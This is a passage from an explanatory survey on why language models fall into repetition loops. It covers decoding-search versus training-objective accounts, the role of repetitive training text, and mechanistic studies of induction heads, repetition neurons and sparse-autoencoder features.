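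The length of the training examples also mattered. After training on only 150 tokens of repetition, the model resisted short loops, but the reinforcement gradually returned in longer ones.

### Is the fault in the search, the objective or the probabilities?

Researchers disagree about what this implies about language models. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) attribute the problem to searching for the most probable output. They sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence from models for six language directions. The samples matched the lengths and word patterns of real translations reasonably well, and more closely than beam search output did. Empty translations were rare. Depending on the test set, between 3% and 33% of sentences had at least one among their 1,000 samples, and those sentences usually had only one.

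On this view, the most probable translation is weak evidence about the model, because its own probability is tiny. When Sinhala text unlike the training data was translated into English, all 1,000 samples were different for 87% of the sentences. Eikema and Aziz propose drawing a set of samples and choosing the one that is most similar on average to the others. An empty translation would not be chosen, because it resembles none of the others. This method often did about as well as beam search. A single random sample usually did worse, sometimes by a wide margin, so the models' probabilities were far from perfect.

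Even a perfectly trained model can give a bad text the highest probability. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) describes a hypothetical scientific paper with $2^{100}$ good abstracts, all equally likely. If a fraction ε of the training examples is replaced with bad texts, each chosen at random from the same ten, then each bad text has probability ε/10 and each good abstract has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2^{100}$. The bad texts become the most probable once ε exceeds about $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one example in a trillion were bad, the model would rank a bad text first, but sampling would produce one only about once in a trillion draws. With only 20 good abstracts, more than a third of the examples would have to be bad for a bad text to rank first.

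This fits what Yoshida and colleagues found in LLaMA-7B, a base model released in 2023. Its most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, and most of the other prompts asked for a fact with a single answer. They also searched for the most probable output of a given length, using a translation model and a small story model, and nearly all of the longer outputs were fluent. But they could search only up to 12 tokens, which is too short to reveal most loops. Their argument explains why a bad text can be the most probable one, but a further reason, such as self-reinforcement, is needed to explain why that text would be repetitive.

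Welleck and colleagues blame the likelihood objective. They point out that it rewards a good overall distribution but depends little on which token ranks first. It also trains the model to predict one token at a time after real text, so it doesn't correct the errors that build up when the model continues its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Schmidt, Mandt and Hofmann (2019) describe it in *Autoregressive Text Generation Beyond Feedback Loops* as overconfident reliance on earlier predictions.

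Welleck and colleagues report that their model's top prediction was a word from the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, even though the context was real text. The actual next word was a repeat only 49% of the time. A perfect model could show the same kind of gap. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a perfect model's top prediction will be heads on every toss. Comparing top predictions with real outcomes therefore can't distinguish a model biased toward repetition from an accurate one whose top predictions happen to be common words.

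Eikema and Aziz make a similar objection about exposure bias. Researchers had studied it only with methods that search for probable outputs, and those methods themselves push the text away from anything in the training data. Unlikelihood training makes greedy decoding work better by using a different objective, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because the original probabilities could still have been accurate.

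Learned probabilities contain errors. One source is the softmax bottleneck. A model computes tens of thousands of token scores from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't represent every possible set of probabilities. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) uses this bottleneck to design a sampling method. Small errors can also add up. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) cites a bound showing that a model can be accurate on each token and still, in the worst case, go badly wrong over a long output.

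However, the errors that researchers have measured are mostly in the opposite direction from looping. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared how unpredictable base models' sampled text is with how unpredictable human text is to the same models. The two should match, but the sampled text was too unpredictable, and the gap grew as the text went on. The error hardly shrank with size in models of up to about 70 billion parameters, and on stories and encyclopedia articles it was only about 11% smaller in a model ten times larger. Lowering the temperature or training a model to follow instructions makes the text more predictable, and the largest instruction-tuned models produced text that was too predictable, an error associated with repetition.

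Strong evidence suggests that the search for high-probability text causes GPT-2's loops. Using the same probabilities, the model looped in most of its greedy outputs, but its sampled outputs looped slightly less often than human text. If the probabilities had strongly favored loops overall, the sampled outputs would have contained more of them.

But samples rarely enter a loop, so they reveal little about what happens inside one. A model could be too erratic on average, as Cao and colleagues found, and still be far too certain after the fifth copy of a sentence. DITTO's better perplexity doesn't prove that the reinforcement was an error either, since normal text contains so few repeated sentences that a model can lose the reinforcement without its perplexity getting worse. Whether it is an error depends on how often people who have just written the same sentence five times write it a sixth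 time.

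## Do loops come from the training text or from the trained network?

People repeat themselves when they write, so a model trained on their writing learns to repeat too. One explanation is that loops are an exaggerated form of this habit, so less repetitive training text would produce fewer of them. Another is that loops depend on the network itself, so two models trained on the same text can behave quite differently. Experiments on training strongly support the first explanation but suggest that the text isn't the only cause.

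### Words that many other words lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blame language itself. They treat generation as a bigram Markov chain. If $B_{ij}$ is the probability that word j comes right after word i, the inflow of word j is the sum of these probabilities over all possible preceding words:

$$\text{inflow}(j) = \sum_i B_{ij}$$

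A word has high inflow if many different words are likely to lead to it. A generator that leaves such a word can easily return to it.

Suppose a language has only four words: "involved", "interested", "succeeded" and "in". No word follows itself, and "in" leads to each of the other three equally often. The table compares two versions of this language. In the first, the other three words also lead to each possible next word equally often. In the second, they lead to "in" more often than to any other word.

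| | No preference | Other words favor "in" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "in" after each other word | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Inflow of "in" | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Chance that "in" leads to "involved in involved in" | 0.012 | 0.071 |

The repeated phrase is almost six times as likely in the second version.

A word's inflow counts every preceding word equally, however rare, while its frequency depends mostly on the common words that lead to it. Fu and colleagues argue that high inflow, rather than high frequency, causes repetition.

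Fu and colleagues' proof doesn't establish this conclusion. It shows that an upper limit on the average probability of repetition rises with inflow, but repetition itself could stay below that limit without becoming more common. To extend the result to neural models, they assume that each step's probabilities differ from a fixed table only by small random amounts that average zero. Self-reinforcement breaks this assumption because its effects don't average to zero.

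They also tried to reduce repetition by merging pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens. In text generated by a model trained on Wikipedia, the share of tokens belonging to a repeated pair was 29%, compared with 37% for nucleus sampling without the merging. Human judges saw little difference, scoring the two methods 3.40 and 3.38 for repetition, and even greedy text got 3.34. One sample from the new method repeated a sentence about a battalion in "Operation Iraqi Freedom", changing little but the month.

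### Training on more and less repetitive text

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested the effect of training text directly. They used five collections: Wikipedia articles, web pages, legal texts and two sets of scientific papers. They sorted the passages in each collection by rep-2, the share of word pairs that are repeats, and divided them into six parts of equal length. Then they trained a separate GPT-2 model from scratch on each part and generated text with greedy decoding. In every collection, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as the training text.

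The most repetitive passages may also differ in subject or style, so sorting changes more than the amount of repetition. A second experiment avoided this problem by training on all the text and changing which tokens the network could use. A transformer draws on earlier tokens through an operation called attention. With repetition dropout, each word pair that occurred more than once in a training passage had a 60% chance of having all its occurrences hidden from attention. Li and colleagues made this random draw separately for each layer of the network. In a control model, they hid the same number of tokens at random. They hid nothing from either model during generation.

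| Training method | Rep-2, Wikipedia | Rep-2, legal texts | Rep-2, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 52% | 74% |
| Random tokens hidden | 38% | 39% | 63% |
| Repeated pairs hidden | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Human text, for comparison | 4% | 3% | 5% |

Hiding repeated pairs reduced loops far more than hiding random tokens did, which is strong evidence that learning from repetition contributes to loops. Hiding the pairs also made the model worse at predicting real text, with perplexity on Wikipedia rising from 22.0 to 28.3.

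The likely reason is that copying is useful. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs in Wikipedia passages. About half were grammatical, a quarter were stock phrases such as "pair of", and a quarter concerned the topic, such as "H. gammarus" in an article about that lobster. When they hid the earlier occurrence of a pair from an ordinary GPT-2, the later one became noticeably less probable only if the pair concerned the topic. A model can predict "pair of" from general patterns in English, but an earlier mention makes "H. gammarus" much easier to predict.

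Repetition dropout left the training text unchanged and removed some of the network's access to it, although Li and colleagues describe the method as a way to control how much repetition the training data contains. The experiment therefore shows that loops depend on learning to use repeated words, which involves the network as much as the text.

They did change the text itself in a test with Llama 2, a base model with 7 billion parameters. Before further training, its greedy output had a rep-2 of 48%. Training it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with a rep-2 of only 5.5%, reduced this to 15%. Training it instead on Wikipedia passages rewritten as instructions, with a rep-2 of 10.3%, raised it to 54%. So the instruction format alone doesn't prevent repetition, although the two training sets differ in many other ways.

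### Can one explanation cover the others?

Li and colleagues go further and argue that rival remedies work because they, too, penalize repeated words in the training text. They tested this with two of those remedies: merging high-inflow pairs, and ScaleGrad, a training method that discourages tokens already in the context. They applied each remedy to repeated words only, and then to an equal number of words chosen at random.

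| Remedy | Training words affected | Rep-2 of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 47% |
| Merge all high-inflow pairs | 31% | 42% |
| Merge only the repeated ones | 8% | 44% |
| Merge as many at random | 8% | 52% |
| ScaleGrad on all earlier words | 100% | 12% |
| ScaleGrad on repeated words only | 19% | 18% |
| ScaleGrad on as many at random | 19% | 23% |

There is good evidence against inflow as an explanation for loops. Merging only the repeated pairs achieved most of the modest reduction in repetition, while merging random high-inflow pairs made the output more repetitive.

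The ScaleGrad result fits the argument less well. Applying ScaleGrad to random words still reduced rep-2 by 24 points, compared with 35 for the full method. Repeated words mattered more than others, but most of the reduction didn't depend on selecting them.

There is even less evidence on self-reinforcement. Li and colleagues consider it a by-product of learning from repetition, because topical words in real text also become more probable the second time they appear. In their sample outputs, a model trained with repetition dropout avoids endless loops. Running Xu and colleagues' pasted-sentence experiment on that model would be a more direct test.

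### Repetition comes early in training

A network may also loop because it hasn't finished learning. In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang (2023) trained GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, going through them 100 times. Early in training, the model's top prediction at about 90% of positions was a token already in the context, even though the context was real text. This share fell as training continued.

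After 1,500 steps, the model began getting worse at predicting passages it hadn't seen. Developers often stop training at this point to keep a model from memorizing its training text, but this model still predicted far too many repeated tokens. Further training brought the repetition in its output closer to the human level. But by then it had memorized so much that its continuations no longer fit their prompts.

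Guan and Huang's remedy, self-contrastive training, uses an early version of the model as an example of what to avoid. They freeze a copy of the model after brief training and then train the model further on combined scores:

$$f = f_{\text{new}} + w f_{\text{early}}$$

Here $f_{\text{early}}$ stands for the frozen copy's token scores and $f_{\text{new}}$ for those of the model still in training. The weight w is 4 wherever the frozen copy's top prediction is a repeated token but the correct token is new, and zero everywhere else. Suppose the frozen copy gives a repeated token a score of 3 and the correct one a score of 1. The formula adds 12 points to the repeated token and 4 to the correct one, so the new model must score the correct token more than 8 points higher than the repeated one to rank it first. After training, the program generates text from the new model alone, which has learned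 to score such repetitions low.

In greedy continuations of Wikipedia text, the share of tokens that had already appeared in the previous 16 fell from 41% to 23%, close to the 17% in human text. The share that had appeared in the previous 128 fell only from 83% to 62%, compared with 46% in human text. Guan and Huang take this as a sign that some loops remain.

They suspected that these loops arise because the model rarely learns how to avoid repetition beyond a single sentence. To test this, they trained GPT-2 on three sets of 20,000 examples built from Wikipedia. Loops ended 60% of its greedy outputs after training on ordinary passages, compared with 96% after training on passages made of 30 unrelated sentences. The passages of unrelated sentences also contained more repeated words than the ordinary ones, because common words recurred.

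In the third set, the sentences were also unrelated, but any five neighboring sentences shared at most one token, usually the period. Only 1.7% of outputs looped. The training text had a large effect on loops, but it was very unnatural, since even "the" could rarely appear in two neighboring sentences.

A network can start repeating itself even when its training data contains almost no repetition. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 random numbers and write the sum of each neighboring pair, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. In correct answers, two neighboring outputs match about one time in 16. Within about 50 training steps, the model's neighboring outputs matched about 80% of the time. The repetition then declined as the model learned the task.

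The untrained network rarely repeated itself, so the tendency must have developed early in training. At the peak of repetition, the network's internal representations of different output positions were nearly parallel, which left it little basis for writing different numbers. When Gopalani and Hu steered attention toward the correct inputs, the representations stayed more distinct and repetition fell. They also found early repetition in two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. The training text alone can't explain these results, but it isn't clear how much of the early tendency remains in a fully trained model.

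### The same text, different networks

If the training text alone determined loops, models trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models in a very simple setting. The procedure gives a model two random tokens, takes its most probable next token, drops the oldest token and repeats:

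$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x p(x \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Because the context is only two tokens long, the finite-state proof for n-gram models applies, and every path must eventually enter a cycle. The shortest possible cycle is a single token that repeats forever, called a fixed point. The fixed-point fraction is the share of 96 random starts that end at a fixed point.

The clearest contrast is between Pythia and GPT-Neo, two families of transformers that the same laboratory trained on a large text collection called the Pile.

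| Model | Fixed-point fraction | Starts ending at the most common endpoint | Most common endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 79% | newline |
| Pythia 160M | 0.43 | 43% | newline |
| Pythia 410M | 0.46 | 45% | newline |
| Pythia 1B | 0.37 | 41% | newline |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.05 | 46% | "side" |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.00 | 54% | newline |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.04 | 59% | newline |

In both the Pythia and GPT-Neo families, many paths lead to the newline token. Pythia then produces newlines forever, while GPT-Neo moves on to something else. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines where the paths lead and that something in the network determines whether they stay there.

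The evidence for this idea is still slight. Among the families in the census that were trained on the Pile, only Pythia has paths that mostly settle on one token. The families also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and the order of their training data. A tokenizer determines how blank lines are split into tokens, so it might affect whether one newline follows another. Vera Zúñiga (2026) reports in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* that rare contexts were no closer to producing the newline than common ones, which is evidence against the simpler possibility that Pythia writes newlines when its input is unfamiliar.

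The census also tested the inflow theory. In 12 of the 13 models with usable data, the most common endpoint was among the top 10% of tokens by inflow. But common words tend to have high inflow, so Vera Zúñiga compared each endpoint with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency. In that comparison, the typical endpoint ranked at the 32nd percentile for inflow, below the 50th expected by chance. Three models had endpoints that weren't English. Measured on text in their own languages, these endpoints ranked at the 6th percentile for Spanish, the 16th for Korean and the 96th for Japanese. Apart from the Japanese case, the paths seem to lead to common tokens, not to tokens with unusually high inflow. This agrees with Li and colleagues' test of the theory.

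Another comparison used a version of Pythia trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. For the 410M model, the fixed-point fraction was 0.43 with deduplication and 0.46 without, a difference of three starts out of 96. This is only weak evidence against the data account, because the deduplicated collection was smaller and the model went through it about one and a half times, which brought back some of the repetition. Deduplication also removes copies of whole documents, whereas Li and colleagues studied words repeated within a passage.

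A fixed-point fraction describes a model's behavior on a tiny fragment of text, and it changes easily. In Vera Zúñiga (2026), *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, putting nine tokens from a table of contents before the two-token context reduced the fraction from 0.43 to 0.02 in the deduplicated Pythia 410M. The same text raised it from 0.21 to 0.98 in Falcon3-1B-Base. With 16 tokens of context instead of two, four of the six models tested had no fixed points. GPT-2's loops arise in much longer contexts, and nobody has shown that the fixed-point fraction predicts them.

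The census compares finished models, so it can't refute experiments that change training and measure the result. Those experiments show that learning from repetition has a large effect on loops, but they don't rule out other causes, and the contrast between Pythia and GPT-Neo suggests there are some. A better test would be to train several kinds of network on the same texts, vary the repetition in those texts, and count loops in output of normal length.

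### Repeated text can build copying or damage it

The two accounts overlap because training text helps determine which circuits a network develops. Induction heads, the components that support copying, form only if copying helps with prediction. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained 60 small transformers on artificial text, varying how often a token recurred in a passage and how reliably it was followed by the same token as the first time.

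Reliability, meaning how often the same token followed again, mattered more than frequency. When 10% of tokens were recurrences of this kind, induction heads formed at a reliability of 30% or more, but not at 20%. At 10% reliability, they never formed, however often tokens recurred. In other artificial texts, where each word was otherwise independent of the one before, even very frequent and reliable repetition wasn't enough to produce induction heads by the main measure.

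Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) showed in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that the training signal matters as well as the text. They trained a billion-parameter model on the Pile but ignored its errors on the 32% of tokens that it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching token. The model still received these tokens as context, but training did less to reinforce copying.

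After 5,000 training steps, Şahin and colleagues gave the model a random sequence of tokens followed by most of the same sequence, and tested whether it could predict the next token. It was right 13% of the time, compared with 94% for an ordinary model. A control model whose training ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens also scored 94%. The model whose training rewarded copying less developed fewer and weaker induction heads than the ordinary one, even though both were trained on the same text.

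Repeating whole documents has a different effect from repeating words within a passage. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly unique text plus a small set of documents repeated many times. A moderate number of repetitions did the most harm, possibly because memorizing the documents took up much of the network's capacity. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform about as well as a model half its size.

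Training on repeated documents harmed copying most. When these documents made up just 3% of training, they harmed a model's prediction of ordinary text by at most as much as making the model 15% smaller. But on a test with 11 copies of the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, some models performed like ones a third as large. These models also had weaker induction heads. In the worst-affected models, prediction of the paragraph didn't improve with additional copies, so the usual self-reinforcement had disappeared.

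*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the overall harm from repeated training documents under more modern training conditions. In the worst case, a 344-million-parameter model trained with repeated documents did only as well as one trained without them using two-thirds as much computation.

Neither study of repeated documents measured loops. If self-reinforcement keeps loops going, models damaged in this way might loop less, and removing duplicate documents could make loops more common while improving the model in other ways. But weaker induction heads wouldn't necessarily prevent loops, because *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) found that several mechanisms can produce the same repetition.

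## Which parts of a transformer keep a loop going?

Some parts of a transformer copy earlier text, and researchers can stop some loops by switching those parts off. No single part accounts for all loops. Loops that arise from ordinary text seem to begin without a distinct copying circuit, but they may depend on copying later, as the repetitions increase.

A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, whose units (neurons) work on one token position at a time. An attention head scores every earlier position for its relevance to the current one. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, just as it turns token scores into probabilities. The head then adds up information from all these positions in proportion to their weights and passes the result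 to later layers.

### How an induction head copies

Copying takes two attention heads in different layers. Suppose GPT-2 has written "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" once in the unicorn story and has now written "Universidad Nacional" again. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token.

In the earlier layer, a head attends from each token to the one just before it and records what that token was. The first "Autónoma" now includes a record that "Nacional" preceded it. In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Nacional", with these records. It finds the best match at the first "Autónoma", attends there, and raises the score of "Autónoma" as the next token. Once the model has written that word, the same two steps raise the score of "de" and then of "México".

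The circuit needs only matching text, regardless of its meaning. That would explain why Xu and colleagues found that even nonsense strings became more probable when they pasted in copies of them.

Every further copy of the phrase adds another match, and all the matches promote the same word. Suppose the story has 200 tokens before the phrase first appears, the phrase is ten tokens long, and a matching token gets 100 times as much weight as any other. With n complete copies in the context, the share of attention that goes to the matches is

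$$\frac{100n}{100n + 9n + 200}$$

| Copies in the context | Attention on the matches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 90% |

The share can't exceed 92%, because each copy also adds nine tokens that don't match. Xu and colleagues also found a steep rise followed by a plateau when they measured self-reinforcement.

Real heads vary more than this. Saanum (2025) gave the model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times and examined the induction heads in one layer. One spread its attention about equally over all the copies, as in the calculation. Another attended most to the latest copy, so it should gain less from the older ones.

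### Neurons that respond to repetition

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) studied the feed-forward networks instead. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models (three English, one Japanese) with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. They compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the second occurrence of a phrase with its average over the 30 tokens from the start of that occurrence.

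Only a few neurons showed a large difference, and the activation of those with the largest kept rising as the loop continued. The last layer had the most of these repetition neurons in all four models, with a smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons in the middle layers detect a repeating pattern and those in the last layer make the model reproduce it.

To test whether the neurons contribute to looping, Hiraoka and Inui took 100 new looping texts per model and ablated the neurons, setting their activations to zero from the point where each text began to repeat. This cut the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, with little harm to perplexity. Ablating randomly chosen neurons had less effect. They attribute roughly 30% of the repetition problem to these neurons and leave open what causes the rest.

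The researchers also boosted the neurons in texts that hadn't looped. This caused more loops, although boosting random neurons also caused many. In a text about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence and then repeated sentences from before the boost, which suggests that the neurons promote copying in general.

So these neurons help sustain repetition, and forcing them on can start it, but the experiments don't establish why an ordinary loop begins. The ranking selects neurons that become more active after a phrase has started to recur, so it would miss a part of the model that acts only beforehand. The ablation doesn't identify the cause either, because a text counted as repetitive only if a phrase occurred three times. Removing the neurons might have prevented the second occurrence or only the third.

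### Repetition features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, therefore used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

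Here $d_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Only a few features are active for any one token, which makes it easier to work out what each one represents. Adding a multiple of $d_i$ to the activations strengthens that feature.

Yao and colleagues first used prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" to measure how much each layer favored another "Jack" over "Jackson". Layers in the middle and at the end contributed most in all three models they tested. They then turned up the features in the most important layers one at a time. They counted a feature as a repetition feature if the resulting text had a repeat score of at least 0.4, where text with no recurring tokens scores zero.

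The table gives average repeat scores on questions that ask for lists, which tend to provoke repetition.

| Model and layer | Unchanged | Other features turned up | Repetition features turned up | Repetition features turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

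Yao and colleagues used this same test to choose the features, so the increases in repetition partly reflect that selection. The decreases are better evidence. They were large for GPT-2 and modest for Gemma. On simple factual questions, where there was little repetition to begin with, the scores barely changed.

The repetition features that appeared on more than one set of questions involved names, times and mathematics, and names were the most common. If that holds up, what keeps a loop going may depend a little on what the loop is about.

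Yao and colleagues say that turning the features down does not harm the models. On the list questions, though, the perplexity of GPT-2's text rose from 8.70 with ordinary greedy decoding to 23.14 with the features turned down, while Llama's fell from 16.72 to 10.39. Neither change is strong evidence about quality, since removing a loop can raise perplexity without making the text worse.

### Do induction heads drown out the rest?

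Induction heads might sustain a loop by overwhelming every other influence on the next token. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, call this toxicity. They split the model's token scores into the part that comes from induction heads, $l_{\text{ind}}$, and the part that comes from other heads, $l_{\text{other}}$. The toxicity ratio compares the sizes of the two parts:

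$$\tau = \frac{\lVert l_{\text{ind}} \rVert}{\lVert l_{\text{ind}} \rVert + \lVert l_{\text{other}} \rVert}$$

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ratio τ climbed sharply over 512 tokens of a repetition task but stayed fairly low on ordinary benchmark questions. The model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy, also shrank much faster when the ratio was high. Entropy decayed at a rate of 1.7 when τ was at least 0.65, compared with 0.3 when τ was below 0.5.

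Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that a high ratio forces the entropy down, but the proof assumes its most important step, that the tokens outside the repeating pattern have a combined probability of at most 1 − τ. A high ratio doesn't guarantee this, because the ratio measures the size of a contribution, not which tokens it favors. A head that raised every token's score by the same amount would increase τ without changing any probability.

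Their remedy divides the output of each induction head by log(t + 2), where t is the number of the generation step. With natural logarithms, that leaves the heads at 22% of normal strength by step 100 and 16% by step 500. Because the formula depends on t alone, the heads also weaken in a long answer that contains no loop. Perplexity rose only from 2.21 to 2.25, but it is a poor test of whether the model can still use what is in its prompt.

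The paper's results are hard to interpret. It reports that the corrected model followed instructions to repeat something up to 512 times, but its comparison of formulas lists a result of 118.9 for the same correction with a target of 512. Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025.

Another limitation is that the task required repetition. Induction heads might play a smaller part when a model gets stuck halfway through a story, even if they dominate when it follows an instruction to repeat.

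### Loops that the prompt didn't ask for

Mahaut and Franzon compared these two situations, mainly in Pythia-1.4B, a base model with 1.4 billion parameters. In the natural condition, the model continued ordinary text from the Pile with greedy decoding, and 82.5% of the prompts led to a loop. In the copying condition, the prompt was text that already repeated, and the model always continued the repetition. The repeated unit was typically about 25 tokens long.

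A reader couldn't tell the resulting loops apart, but the model's internal activity was different.

| | Natural loop | Copying that the prompt demands |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the next token | High from the early cycles | Low at first, rising around the second cycle |
| Attention | Early activity across many heads, with a strong focus on tokens that carry little information | Concentrated in a few heads |
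| Development during training | Appears early, without a distinct circuit | Depends on heads that specialize gradually |

The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompted copying as operating with high confidence. Mahaut and Franzon measured high confidence only from about the second cycle on.

Random sampling also affected the two kinds of loop differently. One natural prompt was the heading of a page offering a free download of the film *Justice League: Doom*. With greedy decoding, the model repeated a similar heading for *Mortal Kombat: Legacy*. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.2, it still looped, but on a heading for the *Justice League* film. At p = 0.6, it wrote an ordinary sentence about superhero films. When the prompt was the *Mortal Kombat* heading, the model repeated that heading at every setting, including p = 1, which excludes no tokens.

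The same pattern held across the prompts. With p below 0.5, nearly all outputs in both conditions still contained repetition, but in the natural condition the repeated text was usually quite different from the greedy version. Adding more cycles to the prompt made the copied text settle on the greedy version, whereas natural loops kept varying. Natural loops therefore seem to reflect a general tendency to repeat something, while prompted copying seems to reflect a tendency to repeat one particular string.

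Mahaut and Franzon interpret natural repetition as a fallback when the model can't retrieve anything relevant from the context. Its early appearance in training fits this interpretation, as do the findings of Guan and Huang, and of Gopalani and Hu, that networks repeat themselves before they have learned much else. On this account, a loop could begin without any contribution from induction heads.

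The attention heads might still keep the loop going later on. As the cycles accumulated, the model became highly certain in both conditions, and the heads' activity leveled off or declined. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that natural loops may shift toward copying from nearby text as the repeated part of the context grows. This would reconcile their results with the ablation experiments, most of which intervene after a loop has started or use a repetitive prompt.

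It is uncertain how widely the distinction applies. Pythia-70M, the smallest model Mahaut and Franzon tested, relied heavily on the same two heads in both conditions. The results for Pythia-6.9B, the largest, mostly agree with those for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but they ran it at reduced numerical precision, which may have distorted the activity they measured. In the larger models, some heads also counteracted repetition during prompted copying, and their activity grew as the copying continued, but their function is unclear.

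### What it costs to remove the copying parts

Induction heads also help with in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, it can learn from labeled examples which kinds of input go with which label. Removing the heads to stop loops can therefore make the model worse at such tasks.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, measured this side effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten short labeled sequences and an eleventh for the model to label. In one task, sequences such as "X H X H" were labeled "Foo" and sequences with no pattern were labeled "Bar". Doan and colleagues ablated either 250 repetition neurons or the top 3% of induction heads (31 of the model's 1,024 heads). The table shows how many percentage points the model lost in recall, the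 share of patterned sequences that it labeled correctly.

| Pattern | Middle-layer neurons removed | Late-layer neurons removed | Induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters (XHXH) | 4 | 43 | 77 |
| Repeated last letter (VDDD) | 2 | 56 | 77 |
| Mirrored letters (XBVBX) | 7 | 68 | 75 |
| A fruit, then an animal | 2 | 38 | 53 |
| A vegetable, then a vehicle | 5 | 59 | 63 |

Some of the loss from removing the heads comes from a shift toward the other label, since recall on the sequences without a pattern rose by 3 to 38 points. The shift can't explain all of the loss, because Doan and colleagues also saw broken output when they removed more of the heads.

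Removing the late neurons and the induction heads together reduced recall by more than 90% on three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues take this as evidence of a chain in which the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons that reproduce it. But in a strict chain, removing either part should do as much damage as removing both. Removing both did more damage than removing either alone, which suggests that the heads and the neurons can each work partly without the other. Hiraoka and Inui's earlier comparison also suggests this, since in two of three English models the layers rich in repetition neurons didn't closely match those rich in induction heads.

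The same ablations did reduce looping. Doan and colleagues took 100 greedy outputs that contained loops and removed parts of the model starting where each loop began. Removing the late neurons cut repetition by up to 40%. Removing 3% of the induction heads reduced it sharply, but removing a larger share brought some of it back. Removing random heads also reduced repetition somewhat, so loops evidently don't depend on induction heads alone.

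Removing the middle-layer neurons gave the best trade-off, because it also reduced repetition and did little harm to performance on other tasks. On translation into English from Czech, German and Chinese, it changed BLEU scores by between −0.8 and +0.2 points, whereas removing the late neurons lowered them by 3.6 to 12 points. When the model judged the sentiment of film reviews after seeing five examples, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.889 to 0.896 without the middle neurons and fell to 0.857 without the late ones.

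Losing induction heads may also do less harm on tasks that depend less on matching patterns in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt ablated attention heads in 12 language models and found that learning from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. These heads encode the task instead of pointing to a word to copy. But many of them start out as induction heads early in training, so a model that never developed induction heads might have trouble developing function-vector heads too.

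Discouraging copying can also make a model worse at tasks that require it. The model that Şahin and colleagues trained with less reward for copying did worse than an ordinary model on most of the tasks whose answer is a word in the prompt.

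## Do larger, tuned and reasoning models still loop?

They do, although rarely in ordinary prose. Looping became less severe as models grew and developers trained them to follow instructions. It came back with reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps. It also affects agents, which are programs that let a model carry out long tasks by calling tools, and models that transcribe documents.

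### Stronger models repeat less and invent more

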